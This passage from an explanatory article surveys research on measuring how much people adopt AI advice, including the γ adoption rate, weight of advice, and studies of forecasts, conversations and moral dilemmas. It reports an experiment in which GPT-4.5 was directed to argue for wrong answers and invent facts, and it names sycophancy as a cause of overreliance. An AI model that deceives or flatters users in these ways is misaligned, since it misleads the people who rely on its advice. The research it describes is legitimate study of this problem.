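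An organisation that could let the AI decide alone might therefore gain little from hiring the second person. The rule makes more sense where law or professional ethics requires a human to approve each decision, which is the setting Berger and colleagues have in mind. It also keeps the AI from influencing the first person, which may help that person keep their skills.

The rule works poorly when people are bad at the task. On hotel reviews, where both people in the chain did little better than chance, it scored about 68.5%. That was better than workers who saw only the AI's answer, but about 6 points below those who also learned the AI's accuracy and more than 18 points below the AI alone.

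Berger and colleagues therefore suggest reserving the most skilled people for the disagreements. In the five datasets in which the same people worked with and without advice, accuracy was 17 points higher when a weak first judge was paired with a strong second judge than when the weak judge received AI advice. When the second judge was also weak, accuracy was 1 point lower than with AI advice.

No one in these datasets worked under the rule. In a real clinic, a second doctor who saw only disputed cases would know that each one was difficult, even without knowing which answer the AI gave. This might make the doctor more careful, or more willing to suspect disease. The comparison also sets up to two people's work against one person's. A fairer test would spend the same extra time on the advised person's hard cases.

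### Too much adoption or too little?

In the law-school experiment, people adopted AI answers too often but lost little by it. In the ten datasets, they adopted too few and lost a good deal. The difference does not come from the benchmark, since Guo and colleagues' hindsight method gives the same verdict on the ten datasets. For every 1,000 cases, the counts of right decisions among the 340 disagreements are:

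| Decision-maker | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Ideal, free to adopt any number of AI answers | 340 |
| Ideal, limited to 97 AI answers | 227 |
| People with AI advice | 175 |

Adopting too few answers accounts for 113 lost cases, and adopting the wrong ones accounts for 52. The second figure tends to be too high because it is judged in hindsight, so the true share of losses from adopting too few is probably even larger. These are averages over many tasks and people, and some individuals may well have adopted too many.

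Differences between the tasks explain part of the contrast. The law-school AI was about as accurate as the people it advised, so neither was right much more often when they disagreed. In the ten datasets, the AI was right in 62% of disagreements, so the appropriate level of reliance was probably higher. The law-school workers also read well-written arguments for the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, whereas most participants in the ten datasets saw only an answer or a confidence score.

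Different estimation methods probably widen the gap. The law-school experiment compared separate groups, which can overstate the reliance level, and the printed algorithm for the mis-reliant benchmark can hide losses from over-reliance. In four of the ten datasets, Berger and colleagues also had to use separate groups, and their rule of entering zero for unanimous cases lowers the estimate. In the other six, people recorded their own answer before seeing the advice and may have been reluctant to give it up.

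The finding of too little adoption is better supported than the finding of too much. For six datasets it is based on people's recorded changes of mind, and the adoption rate of 0.29 is far below the share of disagreements in which the AI was right. The law-school result is stronger evidence that people adopted the wrong answers than that they adopted too many. People in the ten datasets also had trouble telling right advice from wrong, so both analyses found this problem.

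### Newer systems

Most of the AI systems in these studies predate current models. They include a word counter, a statistical risk model and several image classifiers. Only the headline dataset used a chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers scored it as correct on 52% of headlines, partly because they treated "unsure" as an error and it was unsure about 65% of the true headlines.

A more accurate system raises the appropriate level of reliance, unless the people it advises improve as well. If they don't, the old adoption rates would fall even further below that level. But people may adopt a conversational system's answers more readily, because the system can argue for them and reply to objections.

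Some recent experiments still use simple systems. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion and answered again. The suggestions came from a script in the first round and a basic statistical model in the second, and both were right about 73% of the time.

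When the AI disagreed, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time, so γ was 0.43. They switched in 48% of disagreements when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, almost the same as the AI's. When the AI agreed with them, they changed their answer in only 0.68% of cases, which supports the usual assumption that people keep such answers.

Written explanations made participants more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation, but mostly did not make them more selective. Among participants who read an explanation, those with no experience of AI adopted correct advice 76.7% of the time and wrong advice 73.3% of the time, compared with 51.1% and 36.9% for those with experience. Spillner and colleagues did not plan this comparison, so it needs further testing.

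The researchers also hid an instruction inside one explanation to check whether people were reading. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In every case, the AI had agreed with the participant's first answer, and people generally spent about half as long on a suggestion when it matched their own answer. Participants may read explanations mainly when they disagree with the AI.

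*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model. In an experiment with visual puzzles, people who read the explanations agreed with the AI on 84.2% of the puzzles it got right, and found the correct answer on 16.2% of those it got wrong. For people who instead saw the AI's predicted probabilities, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. As in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who saw the more persuasive display agreed with correct advice more often but corrected wrong advice less often.

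These rates include puzzles on which people would have agreed with the AI anyway, so they do not give γ. They imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time and people who read the explanations scored about 57%. People who saw the probabilities scored 60.5%, but the study found no statistical evidence that any of the additions improved on showing the AI's answer alone.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring γ for a modern language model. Students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first two experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for an assigned answer, whether it was right or wrong.

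On the fifth and last question, the adviser always took the opposite side to the student, so the share of students who changed their answer is a γ for that question. The share was 79% in the first experiment, where students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and about 89% in the second, where they did not.

Both experiments used the question on which the student had been least confident. A third experiment used one that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. In that experiment, the adviser persuaded 42% of students to switch when it conversed with them, and 17% when it only stated that the other answer was correct.

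| Setting | γ | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Student drop-out, Spillner and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Conversation, unsure students, with feedback | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Conversation, confident students | 0.42 | none | 0.42 |
| Bare statement, confident students | 0.17 | none | 0.17 |

The table does not show that language models have made people more reliant. Jones and colleagues chose questions by how sure the students were, and estimated that about 40% of the unsure students would have switched by chance. They also told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, which ordinary assistants are not supposed to do. The third experiment compares formats more fairly because it randomly assigned students to a conversation or a bare statement.

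The unsure students showed no sign of telling true advice from false. They adopted false answers slightly more often than true ones, but the difference was not significant. Students did better when they were confident. On the first question of the first two experiments, for which the researchers chose answers that students were sure of, they adopted the adviser's answer in 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Students seem to have needed some knowledge to resist a false argument.

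Feedback affected whom the students believed. In the first experiment, the adviser had been right on all four earlier questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. On the last question, 95% of the first group and 61% of the second switched to its answer. It is reasonable to follow an adviser with a perfect record, even though it was wrong on the last question for about half of the first group. The second group had no such justification, because on a two-option question, an adviser's record of always being wrong is a reason to choose the other answer.

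Without feedback, the same two groups switched 90% and 89% of the time. Students with the unhelpful adviser had received four false arguments in a row, but nobody had told them that any were wrong, and they could not look up the adviser's record. It would therefore be unfair to judge their strategy as though they had known that record.

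## Can the definition be used for numbers, free text or several AI advisers?

Definition 1 requires one unaided judgement, one AI recommendation, and a final decision that either matches the recommendation or doesn't. Sales forecasts, travel plans and career advice rarely meet these requirements.

### Numerical answers

Guo and colleagues concede that a choice between two recommendations may not suit tasks with continuous answers, because people are likely to settle on a number that neither they nor the AI proposed. Suppose someone expects 200 applications for a grant, sees an AI forecast of 300 and submits 240. Under Definition 1, they have not adopted the advice, just as if they had stayed at 200. Someone who always moves nine-tenths of the way to the AI's number also has a γ of 0.

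Researchers who study numerical advice often use the weight of advice instead:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Here the weight is (240 − 200)/(300 − 200), or 0.4, because the person moved 40% of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means they did not move, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice in full. A negative weight means they moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means they overshot it.

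This measure includes γ as a special case. If we code "healthy" as 0 and "diseased" as 1, the weight on each disputed scan in the example is 1 when the person adopts the AI's answer and 0 when they keep their own. The average weight over the 30 disputed scans is 15/30, which is γ. On the other 70 scans, the advice equals the initial answer, so the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined.

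With numerical forecasts, a near-match between the person's first forecast and the AI's can also distort the average weight. If the person had started at 200, the AI had forecast 202 and the person had then submitted 210, the weight would be 10/2, or 5. That one round would count about as much in an average as a dozen rounds with a weight of 0.4, although the advice probably had little to do with the change.

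Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, faced this problem in an experiment with 69 people on a university course. Participants played city managers forecasting quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They gave a first forecast, saw advice and gave a final forecast. The game presented the advice as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had fixed all the numbers in advance.

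To calculate the average weight, Liu and Sinchaisri left out rounds in which the advice was less than five units from the first forecast. They also truncated the weights, setting negative ones to 0 and those above 1 to 1. These choices barely affected the averages. The five-unit rule removed only 3 of 414 rounds, and other rules gave nearly the same results. But truncation gives a person who moves away from the advice the same weight, 0, as one who ignores it.

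The method of combining rounds mattered much more:

| Source of advice | Average weight | Single weight fitted to all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The fitted weight is the single weight that best predicts all the final forecasts. Each round counts in proportion to the square of the gap between the advice and the first forecast, so rounds with large gaps have more influence. If someone ignores advice that is 10 units away and moves 80 units towards advice that is 100 units away, their average weight is 0.4 but their fitted weight is 0.79. The higher fitted weights suggest that participants moved a larger share of the way towards the advice when the gap was large.

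The city's AI system ranks last by one method and first by the other. Neither ranking is reliable, because the differences between the averages were not significant and the fitted weights have wide, overlapping margins of error. The average resembles γ more closely, because both count every disagreement equally.

### Compromising and switching

An average weight of 0.5 can mean that everyone goes halfway to the advice, or that half of them switch completely and the other half don't move. The two patterns can have very different results. Suppose a person's forecasts have an error variance of 400 and the AI's have an error variance of 100. Neither is too high or too low on average, and their errors are unrelated. For someone who always gives the advice a weight of w, the expected squared error is

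(1 − w)² × 400 + w² × 100

| Behaviour | Average weight | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their own forecast | 0 | 400 |
| Half switch completely, half don't move | 0.5 | 250 |
| Everyone goes halfway | 0.5 | 125 |
| Everyone adopts the AI's forecast | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone goes 80% of the way | 0.8 | 80 |

Moving halfway to the AI's answer produces half the squared error of the mixed pattern, because the person's errors and the AI's partly cancel. A study that reports an average weight should therefore also report how often people kept their own answer, compromised or switched completely.

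The best weight on the AI's forecast is the person's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances, here 400/500, or 0.8. Liu and Sinchaisri use the same formula to model how people combine advice, but with the precision people believe each source has. With the true variances, the formula gives a numerical counterpart to γ^r. Someone who moves only halfway to the AI's forecast under-relies on it and would do better to adopt it outright.

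Guo and colleagues' framework can therefore cover numbers, but researchers have to add a payoff that gives credit for near misses and estimate how large each party's errors are. They also need a new benchmark, because the framework's ideal decision-maker can only pick one of the two forecasts. If it cannot tell when the AI is likely to be wrong, it always picks the AI's forecast and has an expected squared error of 100. A person who moves 80% of the way towards the AI's forecast has a lower expected error, even though the benchmark is supposed to be the best possible performance. Guo and colleagues' own analysis of re-arrest probabilities has the same weakness, since participants could report any probability but the ideal decision-maker could only choose between two.

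### Several advisers

When several AI systems give different answers, there is no single y_AI. Tsuchiya and Baba used the majority's answer. A majority always exists when an odd number of systems choose between two answers, but three systems could name three different diagnoses, which leaves no majority. The rule also treats a narrow majority like a unanimous panel, although participants in their study switched to unanimous answers far more often than to narrow-majority ones.

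The alternative is to calculate γ for each system separately. Suppose the person in the example sees a second system's answers as well, and still adopts the first system's answer on 15 of the 30 disputed scans:

| Second system agrees with | Scans | First system's answers adopted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first system | 18 | 13 | 0.72 |
| The person | 12 | 2 | 0.17 |
| **Total** | **30** | **15** | **0.50** |

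The first system's γ is still 0.5, but the person seldom sides with it unless the second system does too. The 13 adoptions in the top row also count towards the second system's γ, and we cannot tell from the recorded answers which system persuaded the person. Reporting a rate for each pattern of agreement is more informative, but it leaves few cases per pattern, especially with five advisers.

The appropriate level of reliance is easier to adapt. On a two-answer question, the ideal decision-maker still chooses between two answers, but the signal now includes every system's recommendation. Researchers have to find out how often the systems make the same mistakes, because five systems that share their errors provide less evidence than five independent ones. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, every AI was a decision tree from the same family of models, trained on 500 cases, so the trees probably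 shared some errors.

For numerical advice, each adviser can have its own weight. When Liu and Sinchaisri's participants saw forecasts from both AI systems, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the city's system, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the participant's own first forecast. This calculation works only if the advisers' numbers differ enough, because if both systems always gave the same forecast, nobody could tell how much each had contributed.

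These weights apply only to advice that people have seen, and people do not always consult an optional adviser. In ten other rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's forecast. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% of rounds with a ten-character code, and 20 of the 69 participants never obtained it. A study of optional advice therefore needs to measure how often people consult the adviser, as well as γ or the weight of advice.

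### Long answers and partial adoption

If a language model answers with several paragraphs and we apply Definition 1 to the whole text, almost every case is a disagreement, because a person and a model almost never write the same 200 words. The person then adopts the recommendation only by submitting it word for word, so γ becomes the share of answers that people leave unedited.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people can rely on parts of an answer while rejecting others. They may accept a model's argument but not its recommendation, or trust its general direction while doubting a particular fact. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured acceptance in two ways and found that the choice of unit can greatly change the result.

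In one study, 180 participants used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as planning a trip or buying a smart lock. Each response had three paragraphs, one for each smaller decision, and participants marked any paragraph they wanted to change. Those who received a response straight away accepted 46% of responses unchanged, but 76% of paragraphs. When the assistant first asked participants two questions about their preferences, they accepted 60% of responses and 83% of paragraphs.

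Zheng and colleagues did not ask participants what they would have chosen alone, so these rates, like the agreement fraction, include suggestions that matched what people already wanted. To calculate γ, researchers could ask people to make the three smaller decisions first, then count only the paragraphs that recommend something different.

They would still need a standard for judging the result. Zheng and colleagues declined to call acceptance over-reliance or rejection under-reliance, because people may ask for a change as a matter of taste. That was sensible for most paragraphs, but two of the three responses each participant saw also broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling a lock installation after the deadline. Even there, accepting a faulty paragraph did not always mean missing the fault, since participants had accepted the paragraph for 24% of the faults they later said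 they had noticed.

Dividing an answer into parts also loses the relations between them. A traveller who accepts a plan's hotel and restaurant but rejects its dates has rejected the plan, even though they accepted two of its three parts.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the user's draft with the final text, for example by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. This would measure partial adoption without requiring a fixed list of decisions. But the number of edits is a poor measure of their importance, since changing "safe" to "unsafe" adds only two letters but reverses the advice.

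### Conversations

In a conversation, people may ask several questions before they decide anything. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* that single exchanges are hard to assess because they may not directly affect the final result. So they planted errors in an assistant's answers and looked for them in people's finished work. In two of their tasks, 77 participants used the assistant to summarise a scientific article and to plan a trip to Copenhagen. The assistant's answers contained 11 planted errors in the first task and 20 in the second. The overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work.

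This score can be calculated without a first answer and works for free text. But it covers only wrong advice, so a participant who ignored the assistant would get the best score, zero, even if they had turned down a lot of good advice. The score also depends on how much people ask and write. In the travel task, the assistant gave false information when participants raised the relevant topic, so those who asked about fewer topics had fewer errors to copy. Dividing by the number of errors each person saw would be fairer, and also tracking correct suggestions would show whether people were rejecting too much.

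Another difficulty is that the AI recommendation is not fixed before the conversation begins. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) had language models answer the last message of 180 conversations, once with the preceding messages and once without. Another model compared the two answers and rated them as materially different in about 45% of cases. Two people who end with the same question may therefore receive different recommendations.

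The recommendation may depend on the user's unaided judgement. Suppose a user writes that a mole is surely harmless and the model agrees, but it would have disagreed and advised seeing a doctor if the question had been neutrally worded. Definition 1 leaves this case out because the two answers match. Ibrahim and colleagues list this tendency to agree with users, known as sycophancy, among the causes of overreliance on language models.

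In a conversation, researchers can fix the recommendation by assigning the model an answer in advance, as Jones and colleagues did with their student participants. They could also record the user's view before the conversation and obtain the model's answer to a neutral version of the question. Either method makes γ well defined, but γ then describes only the start and end of the conversation and misses any influence on which options the user considered or how they understood the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring influence turn by turn, which could capture some of what γ misses. To do this with γ, researchers would have to keep asking users for their current view, and the interruptions might change what users decide.

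### Users with no judgement of their own

People often consult a language model because they have no answer of their own, which leaves γ undefined. Researchers could make people guess first, but giving up a blind guess is very different from giving up a considered judgement.

Researchers can use a control group to estimate γ for the group as a whole, but they must decide what working without AI means. Suppose 80% of people give the model's answer after consulting it. If 10% would have reached that answer by guessing, the estimated γ is (0.80 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.78. If 30% would have found it by searching the web, the estimate is (0.80 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 0.71. Neither control group is correct in general, because without AI some people would have searched, some would have guessed, and others would have given up.

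Records of people's behaviour may help identify who formed a judgement. Liu and colleagues logged mouse and keyboard activity and found that participants with low overreliance scores often read the task carefully at the start. One said, "I had a rough outline in my mind." In the travel task, participants with high scores typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. These patterns are only correlations, and someone can read a task carefully without reaching a view, but researchers could use such records to separate cases where γ applies from cases where people handed the work over and the meaningful measure is how often they delegate.

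### Personal and moral advice

Researchers can still calculate γ when there is no correct answer. If a parent is inclined to refuse a promotion but accepts it after an AI system recommends doing so, that counts as one adoption. But γ^r depends on a payoff, so without one nobody can say whether the parent's reliance is too high or too low.

One possible payoff is how well a decision serves the person's own values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* describes an experiment in which 121 people completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas. For each dilemma, the researchers used these values to infer which decision a participant should favour. Three AI advisers then gave recommendations. One matched both the inferred decision and the participant's values, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the values.

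When participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar dilemma, they picked the one that shared only their values 40% of the time, the one that shared both their values and the decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only the decision 29% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may want an alternative view that appeals to what they care about. The experiment did not measure whether anyone would follow the advice or record what participants would have decided alone. The researchers also acknowledge that the same value can lead people to different actions, so γ cannot be calculated from the results.

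The experiment shows a kind of influence that γ would miss. Suppose an adviser tells the parent to refuse the promotion because a better offer may come later. The parent already meant to refuse, for the sake of the children, so the two agree and Definition 1 excludes the case. But if the parent comes to accept the adviser's reason, they may take the next offer. Researchers could ask for reasons before and after the advice and calculate a separate rate at which people adopt the adviser's reasons, though reasons are harder to match than decisions.

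Willingness to ask for advice is also a poor guide to other kinds of reliance. When participants considered new tasks, they rejected all the advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about which adviser could act for them.

Another problem with basing the payoff on a person's values is that the advice may change them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. However, these people also spent several minutes longer on that stage than the comparison group, and the experiment could not separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra time. If conversations do shift values, a decision can be wrong by the values a person held before the advice but right by those they held afterwards. Researchers would have to choose which values to use, and γ^r would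 depend on their choice.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at outcomes instead, such as whether users achieved their goals or how they felt days or weeks later. They would call it overreliance when someone relies on the model and does not get the desired outcome. A person who follows sensible advice but has bad luck would then count as over-reliant, which is the same weakness that outcome grading has.

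People making a life decision see only the outcome of the option they choose. A doctor who learns the correct diagnosis for a scan can score both her own answer and the AI's, but a parent who takes a promotion never learns how life would have gone without it. Researchers could learn which advice works better on average by randomly giving similar people different advice and comparing how they fare, but they still could not say whether this particular parent should have followed the advice.
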